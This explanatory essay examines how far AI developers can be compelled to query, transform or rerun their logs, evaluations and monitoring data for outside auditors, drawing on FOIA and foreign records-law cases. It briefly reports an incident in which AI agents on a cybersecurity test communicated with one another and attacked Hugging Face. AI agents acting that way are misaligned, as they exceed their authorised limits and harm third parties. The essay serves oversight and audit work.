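# What an AI developer can be compelled to extract for outside auditors

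## What auditors ask for and why producing it takes work

An AI developer is a company that trains and operates advanced AI models. An AI auditor is an outside person or body that checks the developer's claims about those models, or its compliance with the law, with access to material the public cannot see. For most of the industry's history, auditors saw only what developers chose to show them. Legislatures have begun to give auditors rights of access, and courts and regulators have older powers to demand a company's records.

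Some of what auditors want is already in a file that an employee can copy in a minute. Much of the rest has to be extracted, meaning that someone has to get it out of a system in usable form. That can involve searching a database, removing personal details, reading and labeling thousands of conversations, or running a test again. Even when auditors have a right of access, it is largely unsettled how much of this work the developer must do for them.

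### What a developer holds

Developers keep logs, which are stored records of what a model received and produced. When a person chats with a model, the log is a conversation. When the model works as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task over many steps, the log is longer and messier. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes TRACE, a research tool for auditing agents. For each run, TRACE records the model's standing instructions, the full text assembled before every call to the model, the tools available to the agent, each use of those tools, and any changes to the agent's memory or the files in its workspace. A researcher can then look up what the agent saw at each step instead of inferring it from the final output.

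A commercial developer may keep less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, including the plans it rejected, but this advice isn't binding. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), the legal texts call for logs from some AI systems without defining a format for an agent session; the EU's AI Act sets a general minimum of six months for keeping certain logs but allows data-protection law to provide otherwise. So two developers could both comply while one keeps a structured table of sessions and the other keeps raw text, and the same request would take them very different amounts of work.

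Evaluations produce a second body of material. An evaluation is a structured test of a model's abilities or behaviour, and its records include prompts, settings, scores and transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a transcript as the log of an agent's activity on a task: the instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned. Developers also write reports on their evaluations, which outsiders cannot always read. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scale of disclosure, with full internal reports and transcripts at the generous end and a bare assertion at the other. In one case it cites, OpenAI only attested to an outside evaluator that its internal results did not contradict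 the evaluator's findings.

Auditors also ask for monitoring flags. Developers run automated monitors over live traffic, and a monitor that detects something suspicious flags the session. A flag may be small, perhaps a session number, a time and a category, but an auditor who wants to know how often a model misbehaves in real use will want the flags before almost anything else.

The last category is the model's internals. Weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved at particular points in training. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing an input, and developers usually discard them immediately. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes all of these in a long list of things an auditor might need, along with evaluation artifacts,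 system logs, records of computing use, board minutes and interviews with staff.

How secret material is doesn't determine how much work it takes to produce. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) roughly ranks material by security risk, with organization charts and policies carrying little and weights, logs and evaluation artifacts carrying the most. A weight file is about the most sensitive object a developer owns, but it already exists, and a technician could copy it without creating anything. Disclosing a yearly total of flagged sessions might embarrass nobody, but someone would have to compute it first. Arguments about what a developer can be made to disclose go wrong when they treat a reason to keep material secret as evidence that producing it takes work.

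### Who asks

Lawmakers currently focus most on hired auditors. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for instance, the largest developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. It is less clear who will do the audits. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief who now runs a think tank on AI auditing, suggested in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) that existing accounting, assurance and testing firms or startups could do the work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses the wider term "third-party assessment" for all kinds of outside checks, and reports calls for it from policymakers, advocates and the industry.

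Regulators also ask, using whatever powers a statute gives them. Independent researchers usually have no contract with the developer and want to study questions that the developer did not pick. Opponents in a lawsuit can get a court to order the developer to produce evidence, as happened to OpenAI when news publishers sought its ChatGPT logs. These requesters can all want the same table of data, but they differ in what they may see, what they may repeat in public and who pays for their time.

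In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) name trade secrets and privacy as developers' main reasons to resist auditors' requests. Staff time is another. Gomez and colleagues point out that frequent audits mean more interviews, document requests and walkthroughs for the people who also do the safety and engineering work. They add that automated pipelines could supply much of the evidence without repeated manual requests, though developers would have to build and maintain them. How much work a request takes therefore depends partly on what the developer chose to build beforehand.

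### Four tasks that a request can impose

An outside investigation in the summer of 2026 involved every kind of extraction work. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to message one another and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, then sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices for six days in all. OpenAI agreed to the visit, so the case doesn't show what the law compels, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually frank about what the investigators received and what they lacked.

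Handing over a document or dataset that already exists takes the least work. Someone has to find it, perhaps check it for secrets, and copy it. OpenAI had copied the contents of the agents' message board on July 20, and it gave METR the relevant entries. This still involved selection, because the copy held about 20 million files and directories, and METR worked directly with the 1.2 million whose names began with the agents' own marker.

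A query takes more work to produce. It is an instruction that selects stored data and returns it in a chosen arrangement, such as a list, a subset or a count. OpenAI found 1,196 agent transcripts for METR with a simple text search for the message board's location. Such a search is easy to run, but somebody has to choose the terms, which determine the results. On its first two visits, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by looking for signs of the intrusion. The broader search came on the third visit, and METR revised and expanded its account as its data grew.

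Sometimes the data exist but not in the form the requester needs, so somebody has to transform them. This work includes de-identification, which removes or replaces details that could reveal whom a log is about; labelling, in which a person or a model reads each transcript and marks whether some behaviour occurs in it; and joining, in which an engineer matches records from separate systems. METR's transcripts had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct those times within its limits of time and computing power. METR's investigators worked out approximate times themselves and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They delegated most of the reading to AI agents because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). The investigation used roughly $400,000 of free model credits, and METR still expects that the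 agents made errors nobody caught.

The most demanding task is running the model again to generate material that a search of existing records can't supply. METR could not do this with the main model in the incident because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

Auditors often can't rely on the lighter tasks alone. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) sets out the evidence needed for claims that companies commonly make. To check that the deployed agent is the one the company documented, an auditor must match identifiers in the run records against the versions of the model, tools and controls in force, which is a join. To check a claim that rests on an evaluation, an auditor needs, among other things, a rerun with the versions held fixed. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues support a similar conclusion. They trained over a thousand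 small models for each of two simulated audits. In the first, the auditor had to estimate how differently a model treats two groups, and more queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals. Access to internals was decisive in the second, where the auditor had to catch a developer passing off the model's response to one input as its response to another. These were small classifiers, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to frontier models. Still, both audits depended on running the model, and an archive of old outputs would have supported neither very well.

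Suppose, then, that an auditor sends a developer four requests, one for each task:

- Request A: the finished report of an evaluation that the developer has already completed.
- Request B: a count of the agent sessions that a monitor flagged in the last six months.
- Request C: a de-identified sample of transcripts, labelled for a behaviour that nobody has yet labelled.
- Request D: a repeat of a dangerous-capability test (a test of whether the model could help with, say, a cyberattack) on an earlier checkpoint, with the activations recorded.

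All four requests would fit on one page, but the auditor might not know which of them is hard to fulfill. That depends on how the developer stores its data, which the auditor usually cannot see.

### Why look to open-records law

Audit laws for AI are too new to have produced much case law on such requests. The Illinois auditor, for example, will have a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, but it is unclear whether that includes a count nobody has run. Open-records law has faced this problem for much longer. The main US statute is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to request federal agencies' records, according to the National Archives' *FOIA Resources* page. FOIA does not bind companies, so nobody can use it to demand logs from a developer. It is relevant here because it has led to disputes over what an agency already has and what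 it would have to create.

A guide from the House Oversight Democrats explains that an agency need not create a new record for a requester, collect information it lacks, or do research or analyze data. A new record is material that did not exist at the time of the request and that someone would have to make. The rule is easy to apply to paper files, because the requested document either exists or doesn't. It is harder to apply to a database, where the facts sit in separate fields and the page that would answer the question appears only when somebody runs a query. The Cyberlaw Clinic's *CIR v DOJ Data Journalism Amicus* (2019), a brief filed on the requester's side of one such dispute, argued that the rule took shape before databases were common.

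That dispute was *Center for Investigative Reporting v. USDOJ*, which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 2021. A news organization had asked for the number of guns traced back to former police ownership in each year since 2006. The government held the tracing data, and the judges had to consider whether searching it for a total would create a new record. They called this "a question of great importance in the digital age", according to EFF, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case. Request B looks much like this request, with agent sessions in place of guns.

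The comparison with FOIA works well for the narrow question of what counts as already existing in a database, but it weakens as the questions get broader. FOIA serves the public's right to know what its government is doing, and what one requester obtains, another can usually obtain too. An auditor reads records in confidence to check something. Illinois lawmakers deliberately kept the two kinds of access separate. The act exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' work papers held by state officials from the state's own open-records law.

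Exemptions also lower the stakes for an agency when a court decides whether something is a record. The Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* lists nine, covering such things as classified matters, confidential financial information and law enforcement records. An agency that loses the argument over whether a record exists may still be able to withhold it. In the gun-tracing case, the Ninth Circuit spent many pages on whether a clause in federal spending laws kept the data secret. An auditor is supposed to have access to confidential material, so a developer that loses the first argument has fewer grounds for withholding the record, and a court might therefore be slower to rule against it. But the developer can often protect its secrets by controlling how the auditor reads the material, which an agency cannot do when it releases records to the public.

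Agencies also search with public money. The Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024* puts the cost of processing requests that year at $723 million, with 5,638 full-time staff. Requesters cover almost none of it. According to FOIA Advisor, the Justice Department spent $94.66 million administering its share and collected about $36,000 in fees, or roughly four cents for every hundred dollars spent. The Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* records 1,635,055 requests processed across the government in a single year. A rule that spares agencies from doing research for requesters makes sense under that load. A developer with a handful of auditors doesn't face that load, so if the law is to spare it the same work, the reason will have to be the cost or danger of the particular request.

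## When a database query counts as making a new record in United States law

FOIA gives people a right to an agency's records, which is narrower than a right to everything the agency knows. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court accepted that Congress had wanted to widen access to government information, but noted that Congress had granted access only to "agency records". FOIA does not define "record". In *ACLU Immigrants' Rts. Project v. ICE* (2023), a case about immigration data, the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit gave the word its ordinary meaning of information that someone has written down or otherwise preserved in a retrievable form.

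Courts cite the Supreme Court's decision in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975) for the point that FOIA covers only existing records. In *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980), the Court added that FOIA does not require an agency to create documents or to keep them. If an agency has already deleted its data when a request arrives, it has nothing to hand over. An audit law that copied this rule would give auditors little unless another law required developers to keep particular logs.

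The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, applied the rule to computers in *Yeager v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (1982). The court said that an agency cannot avoid disclosure just because searching a computer differs from searching a filing cabinet, but that a requester must take the records as they are. The requester had asked the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to replace the exact place and date of certain events with a region and a span of years, so that the records would no longer be exempt. The court refused to order this because FOIA requires agencies to delete exempt information, not to rewrite it. The ruling is inconvenient for AI auditors because replacing an exact date or place with a vaguer one is a common way to de-identify a conversation log.

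In 1996 Congress amended FOIA to make clear that information in an electronic format can be a record. The amendments required agencies to provide a record in any form or format the requester asks for if it is "readily reproducible" that way. Agencies also had to make reasonable efforts to search electronic records, except where this would significantly interfere with their computer systems. The amendments defined searching as reviewing records "manually or by automated means".

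The House committee that reported on the bill wrote that retrieving data from a database might take codes or "some form of programming", and that this would not amount to creating records. It added that agencies would still not have to create documents that do not exist. A Senate report went a little further and urged agencies to retrieve data to a requester's unusual specifications where they could "reasonably and efficiently" do so. Committee reports are not law, but judges have relied heavily on these two. Judges have still had to decide for themselves when programming goes beyond retrieval. In *National Security Counselors v. CIA* (2012), a federal trial judge in Washington described the task as distinguishing a database search from creating a record or "conducting research" in the database.

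### The gun-tracing query

The gun-tracing case produced the fullest answer so far. When police recover a gun, they can ask the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) to trace it from the manufacturer to the first retail buyer. By April 2018 ATF's database held more than 6.8 million traces in more than 75 tables, with a total of 800 columns. When staff finish a trace, they enter a close-out code for the result. The code S5 generally means they traced the gun to a government or law enforcement agency, and S6, SH and DN also indicate this. So the database already had a field that marked the kind of trace the Center for Investigative Reporting wanted ATF to count.

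ATF argued that the journalists wanted a statistic about the traces, and that no such statistic existed. The district court agreed, because ATF had never prepared an annual report on the subject. Judge Wardlaw (2021), writing for the Ninth Circuit majority in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Justice*, disagreed. She compared querying a database to looking through a filing cabinet, and the results to a stack of redacted papers. She held that if the information and the data fields already exist in the database, the result of a query is an existing record, even if it is a list or spreadsheet that nobody at the agency has seen before. Trial judges had been moving toward this view for years. One observed in 1977 that answering a FOIA request often leaves an agency with a document it did not previously have.

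Wardlaw took much of her reasoning from the data journalists' brief. A paper document has one layout, but a database lets its owner divide and recombine information in many ways. The journalists argued that the agency possesses all of these arrangements. Taken literally, this would mean that an agency "possesses" the findings of studies it has never carried out, because almost any analysis of stored data rearranges it in some sense. Wardlaw asked a narrower question: whether this particular database could return the answer to a reasonable search, or whether getting the answer would take "more significant human analysis".

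She described two ways ATF might respond, neither of which would require its staff to do research. ATF could search for the relevant close-out codes and hand over the matching traces, with redactions, for the journalists to count. Or, if the search automatically displayed the number of matches, ATF could hand over that number. The choice would matter for Request B, the count of flagged agent sessions, because a list of sessions exposes far more about users than a total does. EFF's brief similarly argued that releasing totals is sometimes the only way to satisfy FOIA while protecting sensitive information.

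ATF also objected that its specialists review statistics at several levels before publishing them. Wardlaw answered that ATF chose to do this for its own reports and did not have to for a FOIA request. A developer might likewise object that a raw count of flags is misleading because monitors raise false alarms. On her reasoning, the developer could explain the number to the auditor but could not cite the lack of review as a reason to withhold it.

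Some trial judges had distinguished between kinds of query results. In *National Security Counselors*, the judge required agencies to produce particular points of data, but not a "listing or index" of a database's contents. Wardlaw saw no basis for treating some query results as records and others as something else, and noted that the same trial court had later called the distinction "legal hair-splitting". Her view would help an auditor who wants a list of every dangerous-capability test a developer ran last year, because that list is an index of the developer's test database.

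The Ninth Circuit did not order disclosure but sent the case back to the district court so that ATF could explain what its database could do. ATF had the burden of justifying its refusal, but its evidence described the database only in general terms. It admitted that it could search for the relevant traces but had not tried. The data journalists could say only that, to the best of their knowledge, the database ran on Oracle software. Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented, but his disagreement was about the clause in federal spending laws that ATF had invoked, not about queries.

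### Substitute identifiers in immigration records

A query for a total uses only one field. But auditors often need to connect several sets of records, and the field that connects them may be the one that identifies people. The Second Circuit dealt with this problem in 2023.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) organizes its databases by event, with arrests in one set of data and deportations in another, but its officers can find a person's history by searching for their Alien Identification Number, or A-Number. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked for data on five stages of the deportation process. ICE sent 21 spreadsheets but removed the A-Numbers because they identify people. The ACLU accepted that the numbers were private, but without them it could not tell whether a person in the detention data also appeared in the deportation data. It wanted ICE to replace each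 A-Number with a meaningless code that would be the same for that person in every spreadsheet.

The district court ruled that replacing A-Numbers with other identifiers would create new records, because it regarded the links between events as an abstraction that ICE had not recorded anywhere. The Second Circuit reversed without deciding whether such links are records, a question it said "admits no easy answer". Judge Reena Raggi, who wrote the opinion, relied instead on the difference between a field's content and its function. The content of an A-Number is identifying information, which ICE may withhold. Its function is to link one person's entries, and any string of characters can do that. The replacement adds no information to the records, and a computer can do it without anyone exercising judgment.

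Raggi compared the agency to one that keeps files on individuals in a locked vault, where the public has a right to the files but not to the combination. The agency cannot withhold the files just because it may keep the combination secret. It has to open the vault itself or change the combination. The analogy is persuasive about secrecy but less so about whether the record exists, because the vault already holds a file on each person, whereas ICE's databases hold scattered events that someone has to bring together. A better reason for the result is that ICE's own officers brought those events together, case by case, in their ordinary work.

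She also warned that a ruling for ICE would give agencies an incentive to make an exempt field the only link between their records, which would keep the public from seeing how those records connect. She did not suggest that ICE had intended this. Developers face the same design choice. Suppose that only an account number connects a user's sessions, and that an auditor wants to know whether people whom the model refused to help came back later and got help by splitting up the task. If the developer removed the account numbers without replacing them, the auditor could not find out. Under Raggi's reasoning, the developer would have to supply substitute codes.

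The decision gives less support for requiring de-identification in general. Raggi distinguished *Yeager* because making dates and places vaguer would have changed the substance of the records. In 2012 her court had also stopped a district judge from replacing classified words with a neutral phrase the judge had written, which would have changed the record's content and required judgment. A developer can swap account numbers automatically, but users also put names, employers and medical details into their messages. Someone has to find those details and decide what to write instead, which judges refused to require in the older cases. Requiring a developer to delete them would be easier to justify, since FOIA requires agencies to remove exempt passages and release the rest where they can reasonably separate the two.

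Raggi limited the holding to ICE's circumstances, and her task was easier because ICE had conceded that the substitution would not be too burdensome. She left open whether ICE might have to produce what the parties called a "Big Spreadsheet", with everything about one person on a single line. Two district courts had ruled that making a similar report would create a record. Under the solution she approved, ICE supplies tables with matching codes and the ACLU joins them. An AI auditor with good technical staff could often work from tables like these, without the developer having to build a combined report.

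### Maps, programs and screenshots

Judges have refused several requests for information that an agency arguably had. Stephen Aguiar's conviction on drug charges in 2011 rested partly on data from a GPS tracker that DEA agents had put on his car. He later asked for the map images the agents had watched. The DEA sent him 351 pages of latitudes and longitudes, which he could not use because he was in prison without internet access or maps. Lawyers appointed by the appeals court to support him argued that the record was the car's location and that a map was only another "form or format" of it, just as a scatter plot is another format for a list of paired values.

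Judge Rogers rejected this argument for the D.C. Circuit in *Aguiar v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2021). She reasoned that two things can present the same information without being formats of one record. The DEA had not disputed that the maps were "readily reproducible", so the ease of making something does not help a requester if the court regards it as a new record.

The holding is narrower than this reasoning suggests. The DEA had retired its mapping software before Aguiar's request and had kept none of the images, which had appeared only briefly on agents' screens. New maps would also have required "editorial judgment". According to the Department of Justice's *Aguilar v. DEA* (2018), a summary of the trial ruling, the trial judge noted that they would add streets, place names, and Google's logo and styling.

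The court in Rogers expressly left open what happens when an agency stores data in one way but usually looks at it in another. The Second Circuit said it had to address this question because ICE stored its data by event but looked up individuals in the regular course of business. It decided against ICE. After these two cases, how the holder itself uses the data seems to matter a great deal. If a developer stored agent sessions as raw streams of events, but its engineers read them in a viewer that turned them into legible transcripts, an auditor's request for the transcripts would put the developer in much the same position as ICE. If the developer had scrapped the viewer years ago, its position would be closer to the DEA's.

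In January 2025 a trial judge in Washington held in *Gelb v. Department of Defense* that the Pentagon's finance agency did not have to "create a computer program that obtains and synthesizes information from multiple databases" (quoted in Heise and Huff, 2026, *FOIA Court Case Update*). The requester wanted a report of government checks and electronic payments of $100,000 or more, issued between 2017 and 2020, that nobody had cashed. The court-records service PacerMonitor (2025) shows an appeal filed on January 17, 2025, and Heise and Huff listed it as still pending a year later.

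*Gelb* is hard to reconcile with the House committee's remark that retrieving data may take programming. One way to do so is to emphasize the word "synthesizes". On that reading, a program that pulls out every row matching a description performs a search, but one that must compare several databases to determine whether a payment is still uncashed arguably produces a conclusion that none of them contains. This would be a problem for AI auditors, who often need joins across separate systems. They would do better to request the separate tables with a common key and do the matching themselves, as the ACLU proposed.

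The Fifth Circuit interpreted the law more strictly in March 2026, in *Hagar v. Federal Bureau of Investigation*. Michael Hagar had asked for the header of an email he had sent, which the FBI had obtained while investigating him. A header records an email's path through the mail servers, with times and addresses. An FBI employee can display it in Microsoft Outlook by opening the File tab and then the message's properties, but the FBI said it would have to copy and paste the header into a separate file to release it. Judge Higginson (2026) held that this would create a new record, while acknowledging that it would take "only a few steps".

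Higginson relied on his court's decision in *Rutila v. Department of Transportation* (2023), about a request that the Federal Aviation Administration could fulfill only by taking screenshots. The judges there said that an agency must produce information it retains and uses, even in a slightly altered format, but need not make a new record of information it does not store. That distinction is sensible, but Higginson seems to have put the email header on the wrong side of it. The FBI had the email, and the header was in the email's properties. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, both the information and the field existed. The way the parties argued the case may also have affected the decision. Hagar represented himself and offered no evidence against the FBI's description of the work, and neither side discussed *Rutila*.

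If other courts followed *Hagar*, the rule on queries could lose much of its effect. People usually read a log through software, and exporting it means copying it from the software into a file. A holder could claim that nearly every export is a new record.

The Ninth Circuit's *Carlborg v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) looks similar but is easier to defend. Robert Carlborg had asked for screenshots of the contents of agency files and had given detailed instructions for making them. The judges accepted that the files might contain data on the size of each message, but said that the "composite record" Carlborg had specified did not exist. Their August memorandum is not precedent. It does not contradict the earlier opinion by Wardlaw, who was also on this panel, because Carlborg had asked for screenshots. A request for the message sizes as data might have turned out differently.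 An auditor should therefore ask for the fields and let the developer choose how to export them.

### Systems that keep changing

*Hagar* is much harder to reconcile with *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*, which Judge Randolph Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided in August 2024. The FBI uses a computer system to process FOIA requests, and the plaintiffs wanted the entries about their own earlier requests. The FBI had released what the system could export in normal use but withheld the contents of fourteen tabs. It called the system "living, breathing" and argued that information in these tabs changed too often to count as a record. It also said it could release the entries only by taking screenshots, which would be new records.

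Moss rejected both arguments. He pointed out that a word-processing file also changes with every keystroke, and that a document stored on an agency's computer for a decade is a record even though someone could still overwrite it. The plaintiffs had asked for the entries, not for screenshots, which were just one way to deliver them. The FBI could instead use an export script, which Moss said it could write if necessary. The public had a right to the information in the system even though the system had no export button.

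Developers' systems change constantly too. New sessions arrive in monitoring databases, and agents rewrite their own memory files as they work. Under Moss's approach, an auditor could obtain whatever such a system contains, but not earlier contents that the developer has overwritten. But he said that the FBI should have preserved all relevant entries as soon as the requests arrived. He saw no need to decide when data are too short-lived to be a record, a question that a request for a model's activations would raise immediately.

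### A working test and the remaining disagreements

Most of these decisions fit a fairly simple test. A request is for an existing record if the data and fields already existed when the request arrived, if a search, query or extraction script can retrieve them, and if the output contains nothing that someone had to add by interpretation or judgment. *Hagar* does not fit this test, and *Gelb* fits only if the word "synthesizes" matters in the way suggested above.

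Request A, for a finished evaluation report, passes easily. Request B passes if the monitor writes each flag to a dated field and the developer's database can return the matching sessions or count them. The request probably fails if the only trace of a flag is a discussion among engineers that someone would have to read and interpret. Request D fails because it requires a new run of the model.

The parts of Request C, for a de-identified and labelled sample of transcripts, need to be considered separately. Drawing the sample is a query, at least if the auditor specifies how to draw it. Substituting codes for account numbers is what the Second Circuit approved. *Yeager* weighs against requiring the developer to rewrite personal details inside the messages. Labelling transcripts for a behaviour that hasn't been labelled before seems to create new information, since a person has to decide whether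 each transcript shows the behaviour.

But a developer may not need a person for that, since a model can label ten thousand transcripts overnight from one instruction. It is unclear from the FOIA cases whether this is a query. Wardlaw set the limit at "human analysis", and an auditor could argue that no human analyzes anything here. Raggi approved an automatic substitution partly because it involved no analysis, research or judgment by the agency, and a developer could reply that a model's label is a judgment however quickly it is produced. The developer has the better argument, because the label is new content and depends on the instructions that someone wrote for the model. Still, searching and analyzing differed much more in 1996, when Congress amended FOIA.

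The burden of proof may decide more of these disputes than the test does. In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), the Supreme Court said that an agency must prove that the materials sought are not agency records. Wardlaw read this to cover whether a record currently exists, which makes sense because only the agency knows how its database works. But this gives requesters limited protection, because judges presume that an agency's sworn statements are made in good faith, and requesters seldom have evidence against them. ATF lost its early victory because its description of the database was vague. The FBI won against Hagar with a specific account of copying and pasting that he could not contradict. If a developer's engineer swore that no query could produce a count, an AI auditor would also have little evidence to offer in reply, unless the audit law let the auditor inspect the database's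 structure or watch someone try the query.

Courts still disagree about several parts of the test. The Fifth Circuit treats a screenshot or a pasted header as a new record, and Higginson noted that the Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion about screenshots in 2016. Moss, however, treated them as a way to deliver an existing record. On writing code, *Gelb* is hard to reconcile with *Shapiro* and with a 2019 ruling from the same Washington trial court that new code for locating and extracting data does not create a record.

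Courts also disagree about whether agencies must create substitute codes. In 2021 a trial judge in Washington said that the tax authorities did not have to create anonymous identifiers for the officers named in their records. The Fifth Circuit had held in 2003 that replacing redacted information with new information creates a record. Raggi thought the Fifth Circuit case was different because hers involved a key rather than content, but a court that rejected her distinction would probably rule for the agency.

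Courts also disagree about the meaning of "form or format". In *Sai v. TSA* (2020), a Washington trial judge read "form" to mean the medium, such as paper or a thumb drive, and "format" to mean the file type, such as PDF. The Second Circuit found this too narrow and thought the words could also cover how an agency arranges the data. If *Sai* is right, a developer that keeps its agent logs chronologically could send them to an auditor as a spreadsheet without reordering them. Under the broader reading, the auditor could ask the developer to group them by agent, if it could readily do so.

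## Tests based on the effort a retrieval takes in other legal systems

American courts mostly ask whether a record already exists, and they disagree about whether a query creates a new one. In several other legal systems, the test is whether the holder could produce the information by ordinary means. An agency may therefore have to hand over a table that does not yet exist, provided that making it takes no unusual tools, skill or time. The result then depends largely on what counts as unusual. When two people asked public bodies in Toronto and Brussels for much the same kind of table, only the person in Toronto had a right to it.

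### The holder's tools

Rainer Typke had taken the preselection tests that the EU uses to recruit staff. He asked for a table of data on the candidates, their questions, the correct answers, the answers given, and the languages used. Codes would replace the names and the text of the questions, so that he could match entries without seeing private content, as the ACLU wanted to do with immigration records. The recruitment office refused because it had no such table. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, upheld the refusal in *Typke v Commission* (2017).

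The Court started from a rule like the American one: the public has a right to existing documents but cannot make an institution create new ones. It accepted, however, that a rule designed for paper fits databases badly. It held that information counts as an existing document if staff can extract it "by general use through preprogrammed search tools", even if nobody has run that search before, and as a new document if extracting it "calls for a substantial investment". The Court put in the second category any information whose extraction requires changing the database's organization or "the search tools currently available".

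The Court never said how many hours or euros make an investment substantial. It observed that ordinary users of a database, who rely on preprogrammed searches, generally don't need to make one. It then treated writing a new query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, as programming, and therefore as creating a new document. But an experienced engineer can write many SQL queries in five minutes, which is hardly a substantial investment. The Court seems to have accepted this, since it said that even a document someone could generate "very easily" from a database might not be an existing one. In practice, its test depends on which search tools are already available rather than on how much effort a retrieval takes.

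Typke had argued that the query language was itself the available search tool, because it lets a user ask whatever they like. The Court's distinction between users and programmers may suit a recruitment office, but it suits an AI developer less well, because many users of its log database are engineers who routinely write queries. The Court also said that applicants would in principle get the same information as the institution's staff. Under an AI audit law that borrowed this test, an auditor who sent Request B, for a count of flagged sessions, would get the count if the developer's monitoring dashboard had a date filter. If an engineer had to write a query, the developer could cite the result in *Typke*, and the auditor could cite the principle of equal access with staff.

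The Toronto request came from James Rankin, a newspaper reporter who wanted to test the city police's claim that they did not engage in racial profiling. He asked for data from two police databases, with a random number replacing each person's identifying details, so that he could tell when the same person had been arrested more than once. Ontario's statute defines a record to include one "capable of being produced from a machine readable record" by means of hardware, software and "technical expertise normally used by the institution". The police had the expertise but would have had to write a new algorithm. Their analyst estimated that this would take two weeks and expected the unique identifiers to be at most 65 to 70% accurate. A lower court ruled for the police because the program did not yet exist and so was not software they normally used.

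Justice Moldaver of the Court of Appeal for Ontario reversed that ruling in *Toronto Police Services Board v. Information and Privacy Commissioner* (2009). He held that if an institution's staff can write the program with the software they already have, its output is a record. He relied partly on the official fee schedule, which charges a requester $15 for each 15 minutes spent developing a program. The police argued that this covered only programs they chose to write, but he thought that reading too narrow. At the scheduled rate, two weeks of one person's time (about 75 hours) would cost Rankin roughly $4,500.

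Moldaver only had to decide whether an adjudicator's earlier reading of the statute was reasonable, and he left open whether an institution must buy software it could not write itself. A regulation also excludes records whose production would "unreasonably interfere with the operations of an institution". The police had relied on this exclusion earlier but did not pursue it on appeal. Even with these limits, the Ontario test would require a great deal of an AI developer, because the developer could hardly claim that writing a script was beyond its normal expertise.

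Under section 17 of Australia's Freedom of Information Act, if an agency could produce a written document using a computer or other equipment "ordinarily available to the agency" for retrieving or collating stored information, it must treat the request as if it already had the document. The agency need not do so if the work would "substantially and unreasonably divert the resources of the agency from its other operations".

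In the Federal Court of Australia's *Collection Point Pty Ltd v Commissioner of Taxation* (2013), a company that recovers unclaimed money for clients wanted the tax office's registers of unclaimed pension savings. Producing them would have taken a programmer seven days and cost about $7,000. The tax office estimated another $60,000 for junior staff to review the material, which the company disputed. The company argued that "computer" meant hardware, which the tax office had, and that the cost of new software mattered only under the second rule. The judges instead read the word to mean a working system that includes its software, so the need for a new program could defeat the request before anyone considered the burden.

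They added that it would not always do so, because an agency might "routinely commission or retain staff to produce new computer programs of the necessary kind", in which case such programs could be ordinarily available to it. That description fits most AI developers fairly well. The tax office also acknowledged that having to create a search query would probably not excuse an agency, so Typke might have had a better chance in Australia.

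### Skill and judgment

The UK's Freedom of Information Act covers "information recorded in any form", so it matters less whether a finished document exists. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the act, says in *Determining whether we hold information* that an authority with the "building blocks" of an answer probably holds the answer too, unless putting them together takes particular skills or expertise. According to the ICO, using a query language creates no new information because it only filters what is there. The ICO also treats an email's routing history as information the authority holds, so Michael Hagar's request for an email header might well have succeeded in the UK.

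Two of the ICO's examples show how the skill needed to retrieve information affects whether a public body holds it. In the first, Michael Johnson asked how many claims each of certain High Court judges had struck out over four years. The Ministry of Justice would have had to search thousands of paper files, in which clerks had commonly used four different phrases to record a strike-out. A tribunal found that the ministry held the information, because it could easily brief someone on those phrases and the rest was simple arithmetic. In the second, someone asked a hospital trust whether certain operations had been "successful". The trust did not hold that information, because a medical expert would have had to read each patient's notes and decide.

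The ICO suggests asking whether anyone with similar skills would reach the same result from the same data. Plotting a graph on a logarithmic scale takes some mathematics, but everyone who can do it should produce the same graph. This test is more useful for Request C, the sample of transcripts labelled for a new behaviour, than the American distinction between retrieval and analysis. Competent readers will nearly always agree on whether "the agent ran a command that deletes files", so that label resembles a strike-out. They will often disagree on whether "the agent tried to mislead its user", so that label resembles a successful operation. An auditor could therefore improve a request by defining the behaviour precisely. Using a model to do the labelling doesn't remove this problem, because a different model, or the same one with different instructions, may give different labels.

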